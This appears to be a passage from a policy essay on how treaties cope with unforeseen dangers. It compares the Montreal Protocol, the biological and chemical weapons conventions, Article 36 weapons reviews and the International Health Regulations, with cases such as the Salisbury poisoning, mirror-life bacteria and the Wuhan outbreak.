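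Scientists could trace these emissions only because two stations happened to be downwind. Nobody located the source of the rest, and large parts of the world have no such stations. The Ozone Secretariat reported that when the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, they discussed building more stations in the global South but could not agree on how to run them. They also considered HFC-23, a by-product of chemical manufacture whose measured concentration in the air does not match what governments report. They asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily. Two months earlier, the World Meteorological Organization had warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

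The treaties have nevertheless achieved most of what governments wanted. The parties have phased out 99.5% of the controlled ozone-depleting substances. The WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that scientists in the 2022 assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if policies stayed as they were. The scientific panel has since published the executive summary of its next assessment, and the full text is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

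The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, and a NASA scientist estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000. The previous year's hole was small, so the size of the hole in a single year is weak evidence of either recovery or a setback.

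### Payoffs or institutions

In his 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft*, Barrett explains the success of the Montreal Protocol by what each country stood to gain. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over more than a century. The estimated benefit was nearly $1.4 trillion even if the United States cut its CFCs alone. The benefit estimates depend heavily on how one values lives so far in the future, but the benefit would exceed the cost even if it were one-fiftieth as large.

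A country with so much to gain would act without a treaty, but it needs one to stop other countries from relying on its efforts and to stop CFC factories from moving abroad. The trade restrictions served both purposes. Suppose again that each of ten states can pay 5 for a safeguard and that each payment gives each of them a benefit of 1, so a state that pays is worse off by 4. Suppose also that trade with each other state is worth 1, and that states that join the treaty pay for the safeguard and refuse to trade with those that stay out. If seven others have joined, a state that stays out loses 7 in trade. If it joins, it loses 4 on the safeguard and 2 in trade with the remaining outsiders, a total of 6, so it joins. If only six others have joined, it loses 6 by staying out and 7 by joining, so it stays out.

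The trade ban therefore turns this prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game. Negotiators only have to get eight states to join together, and the other two will then follow. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least eleven countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane argued that governments often miss agreements that would benefit all of them because they lack reliable information about one another and because each new bargain takes effort to negotiate. A regime reduces both problems and brings the same governments together repeatedly. *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks*, a forum post by a doctoral student in international relations, adds that institutions let states link issues, for example by raising tariffs on a partner that breaks an arms agreement.

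*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), by Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal, proposes that regimes differ so much because governments design each one to suit the problem they face. One of its conjectures is that the less governments know about the state of the world, the more flexible they make the agreement. It distinguishes escape clauses, which let a government suspend its duties in an emergency, from procedures for renegotiating the agreement itself. The adjustment clause is a renegotiation procedure. The negotiators of 1987 did not know how much ozone CFCs would destroy or how quickly substitutes would appear, and they wrote a treaty that the parties could tighten within months.

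Both explanations allow for trade restrictions and expert panels, but they differ on whether the same procedures would work without the favourable payoffs. Barrett's account implies that they would fail, and the record of the climate treaties is evidence for this. Their drafters followed the ozone model closely, with a framework convention in 1992, later protocols, yearly meetings and a large scientific panel. But cutting carbon dioxide costs far more than cutting ozone-depleting chemicals, the climate treaties contain no ban on trade with outsiders, and global emissions have continued to grow. The dates when large developing countries joined the Montreal Protocol also fit his account. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had set up the fund.

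The best evidence for the institutional side is that the payoffs changed. In 1987, electronics companies thought they could not clean circuit boards without CFCs. Engineers from these and other companies then served on the panel for substitutes, and many found that water-based cleaners, or no cleaning at all, worked as well and often cost less. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gives this process much of the credit for how fast the parties moved from halving CFCs to eliminating them. If he is right, the institution helped produce the low costs in Barrett's explanation. The CFC-11 episode also fits the institutional account better, because China was a party and the ban on trade with outsiders did not apply to it. Independent measurements and the prospect of facing the other parties every year seem to have been enough to make Beijing act against illegal factories, though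 it also had its own reasons to punish them.

Payoffs probably explain why countries joined the ozone treaties better than the institution does, but the institution better explains how the rules kept up with the science. The difference matters for unforeseen dangers because governments have no payoffs to compare. In 1973, for example, nobody could have estimated the benefits of banning CFCs. A standing panel of atmospheric scientists could still have existed then, and it might have shortened the time between Molina and Rowland's paper and the first controls.

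### What the treaty could not have covered

The Montreal Protocol adapts well to new chemicals of a known type. The parties have added chemicals several times, and have even extended the treaty to HFCs, which harm the climate rather than the ozone layer. But countries could write the treaty only after somebody had discovered that chlorine and bromine destroy ozone. A rule that bans items by their purpose, as some weapons treaties do, would not have helped either, because people made CFCs to keep food cold.

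The Vienna Convention comes closer to a treaty for unforeseen dangers. Its drafters defined its scope by what they wanted to protect, so it can cover any human activity that threatens the ozone layer. They still had to know that the ozone layer was vulnerable, and they could agree on broad coverage partly because the duties were mild. The Protocol's stricter duties apply only to listed chemicals. Nitrous oxide, which comes mainly from fertilised soils, also destroys ozone, but the parties have never listed it. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) names space debris as a newer threat, and limits on making chemicals would not stop old satellites from burning up in the atmosphere.

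The treaty also has a gap within the class of chemicals it was written for. The parties exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstocks, or raw materials for other chemicals, because they assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the typical leakage at 3.6%, and use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Eos' *repairing the ozone layer may take longer than expected*. Together, these imply emissions about 19 times as high as a 0.5% leak would have produced at the level of use in 2000 (7.2 times the leakage rate and 2.6 times the quantity). Part of the growth comes from making the substitutes that replaced CFCs. Reimann and colleagues estimate that if leakage continues at this rate, ozone outside the polar regions will recover about 7 years later (range 6 to 11). The 99.5% figure cannot include these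 chemicals, because their use has grown. Scientists caught the mistake, as the system is meant to ensure, but only decades after the parties made it.

### Technology and national interest

*A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025) argues that technology poses a distinct cooperation problem because the obstacles change over time. When a technology is new, states do not know its risks and benefits, and the few that can use it have little reason to accept limits, so they agree only on declarations and guidelines. Strict rules become possible later, when states know more and the technology has spread to more of them. By then, industries, laws and habits have grown up around it and changing course is difficult, which Rabitz calls lock-in. He adds that the mild early rules contribute to lock-in because governments usually build on them instead of starting again, so rules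 become more binding over time without changing much in substance.

Rabitz's main examples are nuclear power and synthetic biology. CFCs fit his theory only in part. By 1987 they were in hundreds of millions of refrigerators, yet the parties went from no global limits to a planned phase-out in three years. Lock-in was probably weak because the substitutes did the same job, and the few companies that made most CFCs could sell the substitutes too. Rabitz also notes that a strong outside shock can break an established pattern, and the Antarctic ozone hole was such a shock. The feedstock exemption fits his theory better, because the parties kept an early rule in place while an industry grew up around it. An unforeseen danger from a technology with no ready substitute would presumably look more like his examples than like CFCs.

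Realists, who see world politics as a contest between states with no authority above them, doubt that a treaty's design matters much. Their two main reasons, according to *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks*, are that states worry about relative gains (whether a partner will gain more from a deal than they will) and expect one another to cheat. On this view, the Montreal Protocol worked because the United States, the strongest state, wanted it, and the treaty's procedures would have achieved little if the United States had opposed it.

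The realists can point to recent disputes over money. The Ozone Secretariat reports that governments gave the Multilateral Fund $695 million for 2027–2029, of which only $360 million is new. The previous round was a record $965 million, and the Environmental Investigation Agency had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The secretariat considers the new sum adequate, and the other $335 million is unspent money carried over from earlier. Still, governments are paying less new money while the parties face what the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) calls "an expanding workload".

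Every state in the world has joined the Montreal Protocol and accepted that a majority can tighten its obligations. This is evidence against realism, which predicts that states preoccupied with relative gains would refuse such an adjustment clause. A realist can answer that they accepted it because so little was at stake, since no country's power depended on CFCs. The forum post draws a similar lesson, advising reformers to look for measures that reduce states' economic and military strength as little as possible. When a danger is unforeseen, governments cannot tell in advance whether the measures against it will meet that condition. If the dangerous technology also gives its owners a military advantage, they are likely to contest every adjustment, and may not accept an adjustment clause at all.

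## Bans on biological and chemical weapons not yet invented

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention ban items according to their purpose, a rule known as the general purpose criterion, so the bans also cover weapons invented later. The Montreal Protocol instead lists the chemicals it controls, so its parties must make a new decision to add each new chemical.

### A ban by purpose

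The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 took effect in 1975. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), reproduces Article I, which bans states from ever developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that "have no justification for prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes". The ban applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production", and a second clause bans equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes.

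A laboratory may therefore keep a small culture of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but not enough to fill bombs. A ban that worked by listing organisms would have to either prohibit anthrax, which would stop the vaccine work, or allow it even in quantities large enough for bombs. It would also not cover any organism missing from the list.

Biologists made the first genetically engineered bacterium in 1973, a year after the treaty opened for signature. The drafters could not have listed engineered organisms, but Article I covers them without amendment. The treaty's member states meet about every five years to review it, and they have repeatedly confirmed that the article applies to new science. Article I doesn't mention the use of biological weapons, but the 1996 review conference closed this gap in its final declaration, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation.

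The weakness of a ban based on purpose is that somebody has to judge the purpose. When Switzerland joined the Biological Weapons Convention, it reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment the treaty covered, because hardly any equipment is used only for biological warfare. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), records that the United States objected to states deciding this alone. The United States proposed judging equipment by its design, but the ICRC points out that few items would meet that test.

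### Why the chemical treaty also has lists

Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, and it took effect in 1997. Its 193 members, a count given in TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, run it through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which employs inspectors. Under Article II, as published by the OPCW, chemical weapons include all toxic chemicals and the chemicals used to make them, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". As in the biological treaty, the types and quantities must fit those purposes. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose chemical action on living things can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals.

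That definition covers many medicines and pesticides, and no inspectorate could visit every place that holds one. The drafters therefore added three lists, called schedules, to guide what states declare and where inspectors go. Schedule 1 contains chemicals that states developed or used mainly as weapons and that have little or no peaceful use, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), which was written for a student simulation of the OPCW. A state may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total. The other two schedules contain chemicals with more civilian uses and have looser rules.

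The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, including chemicals not listed in its schedules. Chlorine is unlisted because water companies use it everywhere. But OPCW investigators concluded in 2020 and 2021 that the Syrian air force had dropped it on people, and the members then suspended Syria's voting rights. If the convention banned only listed chemicals, Syria could have replied that chlorine was legal.

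The permitted purposes can leave a gap in the ban. One of them is law enforcement, which the drafters included so that police could use tear gas. In 2002, Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an anaesthetic gas, and more than 120 hostages died. Governments disagreed for years about whether the law enforcement exception covered such chemicals. In 2021, a majority of those voting decided that the exception does not allow police to spray chemicals that act on the central nervous system. Even when a general purpose criterion covers weapons that its drafters did not foresee, they still need to foresee how people might abuse the purposes they permit.

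### The Salisbury poisoning

In March 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived, but a woman died that July after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison and gave it to her. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret from the 1970s, and the OPCW's laboratories confirmed the finding. At the time, the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules did not list any Novichok. Britain blamed Russia, which denied any part in the attack but did not argue that using an unlisted poison was lawful. The omission made no legal difference, because Article II of the Convention treats any toxic chemical used for murder as a chemical weapon.

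The absence of Novichoks from the schedules did affect inspection and reporting. A laboratory that made one to test gas masks did not have to declare it as a Schedule 1 chemical, the one-tonne limit did not apply, and inspectors had no routine reason to visit. Companies could also trade the ingredients without filing the reports required for scheduled chemicals.

It is harder to say how much this mattered. According to *Information About the Convention*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member must declare any chemical weapons it has within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it. This rule also covers unscheduled chemicals. In 2017 Russia finished destroying the roughly 40,000 tonnes it had declared, none of it Novichok. A government that left a weapon out of that declaration would probably have left it out of a Schedule 1 declaration too. Any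 member can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, whatever chemical it suspects, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. Scheduling would therefore have helped inspectors mainly with laboratories that declared their work honestly.

Governments had known about the Novichoks for years. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on the programme, revealed it in the early 1990s and published chemical structures in a 2008 book. Yet before the treaty's 2013 review, the OPCW's scientific advisers said they had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed. Western governments were reluctant to discuss them openly, partly because a public list also informs anyone who wants to make the weapons. A general purpose criterion avoids this problem because governments can ban a weapon without describing it.

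In November 2019, the members added the Novichoks to Schedule 1 by adopting two proposals, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and the other from Russia. These were the first changes to the schedules since the treaty took effect. The update took more than two years and came into force in June 2020. Ten weeks later, in the next known attack, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight from Siberia. The OPCW found that the poison in his blood resembled the newly listed agents but was not itself on the list.

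### A ban without inspectors

The biological treaty has no schedules and no inspectorate. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, secretly expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, and much of its work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and the Russian government did not admit to the programme until 1992.

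Soviet scientists used genetic engineering, which the drafters had not foreseen. Article I still banned the scientists' work, so better wording would not have helped. Foreign governments had no right to inspect the laboratories, and Biopreparat could plausibly claim that its work served permitted purposes.

From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the treaty. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. The first argument has some merit, because the same tanks can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons, and a state can destroy its stock and regrow it later. But the Soviet programme was so large that even imperfect inspections might have found evidence of it. A state that suspects another of violating the treaty can complain to the UN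 Security Council, but the accused state may hold a veto there.

The Biological Weapons Convention's permanent staff is a three-person support unit that its members set up in 2006. In 2022 they agreed to add a fourth person. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes Outcome Document for Biological Weapons Convention's Ninth Review Conference* called the unit "modestly reinforced". By comparison, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 500 staff.

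An inspectorate doesn't guarantee compliance, as Syria showed. In autumn 2026, a British defence official accused Russia of "continued use of chemical weapons", according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats*. But OPCW investigators can collect samples and publish their findings, which makes a violation harder to deny than the one at Sverdlovsk, which remained in dispute for thirteen years.

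The members of the biological treaty reopened discussion of verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. Under the group's draft report, they would create a scientific advisory body, a body to promote cooperation in biology, and a further group to discuss compliance and verification. The working group, which decides by consensus, failed to adopt a final report in December 2025 (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025). It met twice more in 2026.

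CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva by the analyst Richard Guthrie, describes the August session. By the end, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally, though on the first day several of them had refused to confirm publicly what they had accepted in private. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions, and the United States questioned references to legally binding measures. The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it reports to the 2027 review conference. If the members then only start another process, they may have to wait for the 2032 conference to act on it. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

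Guthrie gives the treaty much of the credit for biological weapons not spreading as widely as many commentators feared. That is plausible, but states had other reasons to avoid these weapons, which are hard to control and may infect the army that uses them. The treaty is better evidence that drafters can ban weapons not yet invented than that such a ban restrains a government that wants them.

### Mirror-image bacteria

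Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. In living things, nearly all proteins are left-handed and DNA is right-handed. Chemists already make some mirror-image molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Mirror life would be an organism built entirely from such molecules.

In December 2024, a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, and published a 299-page technical report explaining why. Immune systems recognise molecules largely by shape, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants with little resistance. Viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might not recognise it either. Creating mirror organisms had been a long-term goal for several of the scientists until the analysis changed their minds, according to The Straits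 Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The group thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away. The danger is uncertain, because nobody has observed such an organism. According to British government advisers cited in KZ24's Russian-language article *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, the reversed structure might make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells.

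NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) concludes that the Biological Weapons Convention covers hostile uses of mirror biology. This seems right, since a mirror bacterium is a microbial agent and the treaty covers such agents however they are made. The drafters therefore banned a weapon in 1972 that nobody is expected to be able to make before the mid-2030s.

It's less clear whether Article I covers a mirror bacterium that escapes from peaceful research. The clause on agents requires only a peaceful justification and does not mention hostile intent. NTI's *Risky Business* argues that mirror organisms, unlike mirror molecules, offer no practical benefit. If so, a government could argue that no peaceful purpose justifies this type of agent, and that making one is already illegal. But a biologist who builds one to study the origin of life has a peaceful purpose in the ordinary sense. States have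 invoked Article I against suspected weapons programmes, not against reckless science, and would probably read it narrowly here. The international rules on reporting outbreaks apply whatever the origin, but only once there is an event to report.

A general purpose criterion is poorly suited to preventing accidents, because the people who cause them have no forbidden purpose. A rule against accidents has to specify what researchers may not make, and experts have been trying since 2024 to agree on that limit for mirror life. Participants at a British government roundtable in January 2025 wanted regulators to distinguish mirror components from anything that can replicate itself, according to the summary of the UK government's *Mirror life*. Some scientists would set the limit earlier, at the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the part of a cell that makes proteins, according to the WHO's *Q&A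 on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). An earlier limit leaves a wider margin of safety but rules out more of the useful chemistry.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's March 2026 brief, *Mirror Life*, calls for a global forum to define such limits. It adds that laboratories have already built several basic parts of mirror life, including enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* describes an international panel, led by four experts from the United States, South Africa, Europe and China, that was still preparing its recommendations in June 2026.

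*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the United States try to stop anyone, anywhere from creating mirror life. It calls for work on laws and treaties to start now because they take so long, and would rely on countermeasures and resilience only as limited fallbacks. Prevention is a reasonable exception here to Wildavsky's preference for learning from error, since a mirror bacterium that spread through the environment might leave no chance to correct the mistake.

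All of these documents are advice that no laboratory is bound to follow. But governments have perhaps a decade to act before anyone can make a mirror bacterium, whereas scientists didn't discover that CFCs deplete ozone until more than forty years after the chemicals were invented.

### Reviewing every new weapon

A different kind of rule requires governments to review the legality of new weapons. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The rule covers any new weapon, so its drafters did not have to know what would be invented. The review also comes before use, whereas investigators in Salisbury and Syria arrived after people had been poisoned.

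More than 170 states have accepted this duty, but few are known to carry it out. Researchers in the 2010s, including some at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, usually estimated that fewer than 20 had a regular review procedure, though others may review weapons in secret or case by case. The United States has reviewed its weapons since 1974 although it never joined the protocol, which suggests that a military's own habits matter at least as much as the treaty.

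The article leaves each state to judge its own weapons. States need not publish the results, and no outside body checks whether they carried out a review. A government willing to hide Biopreparat would probably not have let a military lawyer stop it. Even an honest reviewer can apply only existing law, so a weapon that was dangerous in an entirely new way might pass. The duty also covers only what a state means to use in war, so it would not have required a review of CFCs, and it would not require one for a mirror bacterium that a university made out of curiosity.

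## Health rules that cover any emergency, whatever its cause

A ban based on purpose does not cover accidents and natural outbreaks. Governments handle these partly through the International Health Regulations, binding rules that 197 states have accepted and the World Health Organization (WHO) administers. Since 2007, the regulations have required each government to report any event in its territory that might spread disease to other countries, even if nobody knows the cause.

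### From six diseases to any event

Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, trace the regulations to nineteenth-century conventions through which European governments tried to keep out cholera, and later plague and yellow fever. In 1951, the WHO's members adopted common rules for these three diseases and for smallpox, typhus and relapsing fever. They removed typhus and relapsing fever in 1969, when they gave the regulations their present name, and smallpox in 1981, after vaccination had wiped it out. While the list was shrinking, doctors were identifying new diseases, including Ebola in 1976 and AIDS in 1981. The members called for a revision in 1995 but did not adopt one until 2005.

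Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) prompted governments to finish revising the International Health Regulations. The coronavirus that causes it was unknown to science when it began infecting people in southern China in November 2002. China had no duty to report the outbreak, because it was not plague, cholera or yellow fever, and the WHO first heard of it through unofficial channels in February 2003. Later that month, an infected doctor stayed at a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. About 8,000 people fell ill and 774 died before health workers stopped the epidemic by isolating patients and tracing their contacts.

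The 2005 revision defines a disease as any illness or medical condition, "irrespective of origin or source", that could significantly harm people. The regulations therefore cover chemical spills, radiation leaks and laboratory-made germs as well as natural infections. If a report concerns radiation, the WHO must pass it on to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Governments must also make sure that local health workers can detect "disease or death above expected levels for the particular time and place". A clinic can do this without knowing what to look for, as long as it knows how many patients it normally sees. The rules cover only harm to human health, so they probably would not apply to a mirror bacterium that attacked only crops.

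### Four questions and a 24-hour limit

Officials decide whether to report an event by using a one-page chart in Annex 2 of the regulations, the *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*. They must always report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype. For any other event of possible international concern, "including those of unknown causes or sources", they must answer four questions:

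- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If any two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. It must always apply the questions to cases of cholera, yellow fever, Ebola and a few other known diseases, but it does not have to report a case if fewer than two answers are yes.

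The 24 hours start only when officials have assessed the event. National authorities may take 48 hours to assess an urgent report, so three days can lawfully pass after they receive it. Local offices must pass such reports on "immediately", a term the regulations do not define in hours.

In 2009, Thomas Haustein and colleagues tested whether officials apply the chart consistently. They sent ten invented events to the office in each country that handles these reports, and about three-quarters of the offices replied. An expert panel judged that five of the events required notification. The median share of offices that agreed with the panel was 82% for these five events and 51% for the other five, so about half of the offices would have reported events unnecessarily in the panel's view. A false alarm is usually the less harmful mistake, so this is a fairly good result for such a loosely worded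 chart. But because the events were invented, the officials did not risk losing any trade or tourism by answering yes.

### Wuhan in December 2019

On 27 December 2019, a hospital in the Chinese city of Wuhan told local health authorities about four patients with an unusual pneumonia, three of them from one family. On 31 December, the city's health commission announced 27 cases, seven of them serious, and linked many of them to a seafood market. The commission said it had found no clear evidence that the disease spread between people. The answers in the table are based only on what was known on each date.

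| Question | 27 December | 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | Unclear, with four patients | Yes, with seven people seriously ill |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Yes, because several relatives had the same strange pneumonia | Yes, because the cause was unknown |
| Risk of international spread? | Unclear | Unclear, though Wuhan has an international airport |
| Risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Unclear | Probably, because the illness resembled SARS |

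A careful official could have waited on 27 December, but by 31 December China had to notify the WHO. On 30 December, a laboratory told doctors at another Wuhan hospital that a patient's sample contained the SARS coronavirus. It was in fact a close relative of that virus, but if officials had accepted the result, they would have had to report the case without answering any of the four questions. Police later reprimanded one of the doctors who had passed the news to colleagues.

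The WHO learned of the cluster on 31 December from the commission's public notice and from a service that collects outbreak reports on the internet. It asked China for confirmation on 1 January. China answered on 3 January, later than the 24 hours the regulations allow for a first reply. By then there were 44 cases. Whether China also missed the deadline for notification depends on when the notification period began. If the national authorities received the report on 31 December and took the full 48 hours to assess it, 3 January was roughly on time.

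The later delays probably did more damage. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January, more than a week after laboratories had begun to decode it, and the authorities did not confirm that the virus spread between people until 20 January. By then Thailand had found a case. The WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, convened an emergency committee on 22 and 23 January, and its members were divided. He declared an international emergency on 30 January, when the virus had reached 18 countries outside China.

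The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded in May 2021 that the WHO's director-general could have declared the emergency on 22 January 2020. It also called February 2020 a lost month, because most governments waited to see what would happen. A separate review committee, which the WHO set up under the International Health Regulations, found that many of the failures came from governments not complying with the rules and fewer from the wording of the rules.

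The chart therefore worked, since officials could answer yes to two of its questions without any notion of a coronavirus pandemic. The rest of the system was weaker, because a declaration mainly leads to recommendations, which the regulations define as non-binding advice.

### Nine declared emergencies

The Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern when an extraordinary event endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. There have been nine such declarations.

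| Emergency | Declared | What people knew about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | April 2009 | New strain of a familiar virus |
| Polio | May 2014 | Familiar virus |
| Ebola in West Africa | August 2014 | Known since 1976 |
| Birth defects and nerve disorders in the Americas | February 2016 | Suspected link to the Zika virus |
| Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | July 2019 | Known since 1976 |
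| Covid-19 | January 2020 | New virus, identified that month |
| Mpox | July 2022 | Familiar virus |
| Mpox | August 2024 | Familiar virus, new variant |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus) | May 2026 | Known since 2007 |

Of the emergencies the WHO has declared, only Covid-19 came from a virus new to science. In 2016, though, the WHO declared an emergency over clusters of babies born with small heads before anyone had shown the cause. Two months later it reported a scientific consensus that Zika was responsible. This is the clearest case of an international alarm based on harm rather than an established cause. The WHO has never declared an emergency over a chemical or radioactive hazard. It did not convene a committee over the Fukushima nuclear accident or the use of chemical weapons in Syria, so the regulations have been applied much more narrowly than their text allows.

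The Director-General also has to use judgement, which caused the delay over Ebola in West Africa. The first patient fell ill in Guinea in December 2013, and Guinea reported the outbreak in March 2014. The WHO declared an emergency on 8 August, when more than 900 people had died. Internal emails that the Associated Press later published showed that senior officials resisted a declaration in June, partly for fear of angering the affected countries and harming their economies. Critics had accused the WHO of spreading unnecessary fear over influenza in 2009, which may have made it more cautious. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,300 people.

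Officials weighed similar concerns during the next large Ebola outbreak, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. In April 2019, the emergency committee advised against a declaration because it saw "no added benefit", although added benefit is not one of the criteria in the regulations. The WHO did not declare an emergency until July, three days after doctors confirmed a case in Goma, a city with an international airport.

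In 2026 the WHO moved much faster. Tedros declared an emergency on 17 May, when officials had reported eight confirmed cases and 80 suspected deaths in the Congolese province of Ituri and two confirmed cases in Uganda, according to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). In remarks published three days later, he said he was the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening the committee (WHO, 2026).

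The early declaration did not stop the epidemic. By 17 November, the WHO (2026) had received reports of more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths in eight Congolese provinces. The death toll was nearly half that in West Africa. The virus had circulated for some time before anyone detected it, no approved vaccine or drug worked against it, and there was fighting in the area. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), published in August, reported that Uganda, which came under the same declaration, had found no new cases since 16 July. Conditions inside each country seem to have mattered more than the date of the declaration. On 27 November, the WHO (2026) updated its recommendations and called for better security and faster research.

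The regulations require every state to build basic capacities, including surveillance, laboratories, trained staff and an emergency plan. Most states had until June 2012 to do this, though they could ask for up to four more years. By late 2014, only 64 governments, about a third, had told the WHO that they met the standard, based on their own assessments. Outside assessments have not been reliable either. The Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first in the world for preparedness in 2019, but the country later recorded more than a million deaths from Covid-19.

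### Why governments hesitate to report

A government that reports an outbreak can lose trade and tourists within days. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, other countries stopped buying its seafood, and estimates of Peru's losses reach about $770 million. After South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus in November 2021, dozens of governments soon banned flights from southern Africa, against the WHO's advice.

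Suppose that reporting an outbreak costs a government 10 in lost business. If it stays silent, there is a 50% chance that the outbreak dies out unnoticed and the government loses nothing. Otherwise the news gets out and the government loses 16, because the outbreak is larger and other countries are angry. Silence then costs 8 on average, so the government stays silent. If the chance of discovery rises to 75%, silence costs 12 on average and the government does better to report. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning explains why early reports of an unknown disease are the hardest to get. Most strange clusters of illness die out, so governments expect to lose little by staying silent, even though a report would help other countries most at that stage.

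The regulations make an outbreak more likely to be discovered by letting the WHO use reports from doctors, journalists and other unofficial sources, and ask the government concerned to confirm them. They also somewhat reduce the harm a country may suffer from reporting an outbreak. The WHO generally doesn't share a government's report with other governments until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread or found that the outbreak needs wider action. It also offers experts and equipment, and advises other countries against needless restrictions. In May 2026 it told them that no country should close its borders over Ebola.

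That last protection is weak. Under Article 43, states may impose stricter measures than the WHO recommends if they can justify them on health grounds, and no body can punish a state whose reasons are poor. An independent panel that reviewed the West African epidemic found that nearly a quarter of the WHO's members had imposed travel bans or other measures the WHO had not recommended. The regulations also provide for no compensation. A government that reports promptly is sure to bear a loss, while the benefit goes mostly to its neighbours, as in the prisoners' dilemma.

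### The 2024 amendments

After Covid-19, governments proposed more than 300 changes to the regulations. They adopted a much smaller set on 1 June 2024, which took effect on 19 September 2025. They kept the four questions but added a specific mention of clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause to the chart. This would have helped in Wuhan, but it is a lesson from the last unforeseen emergency, and the old wording already covered such clusters.

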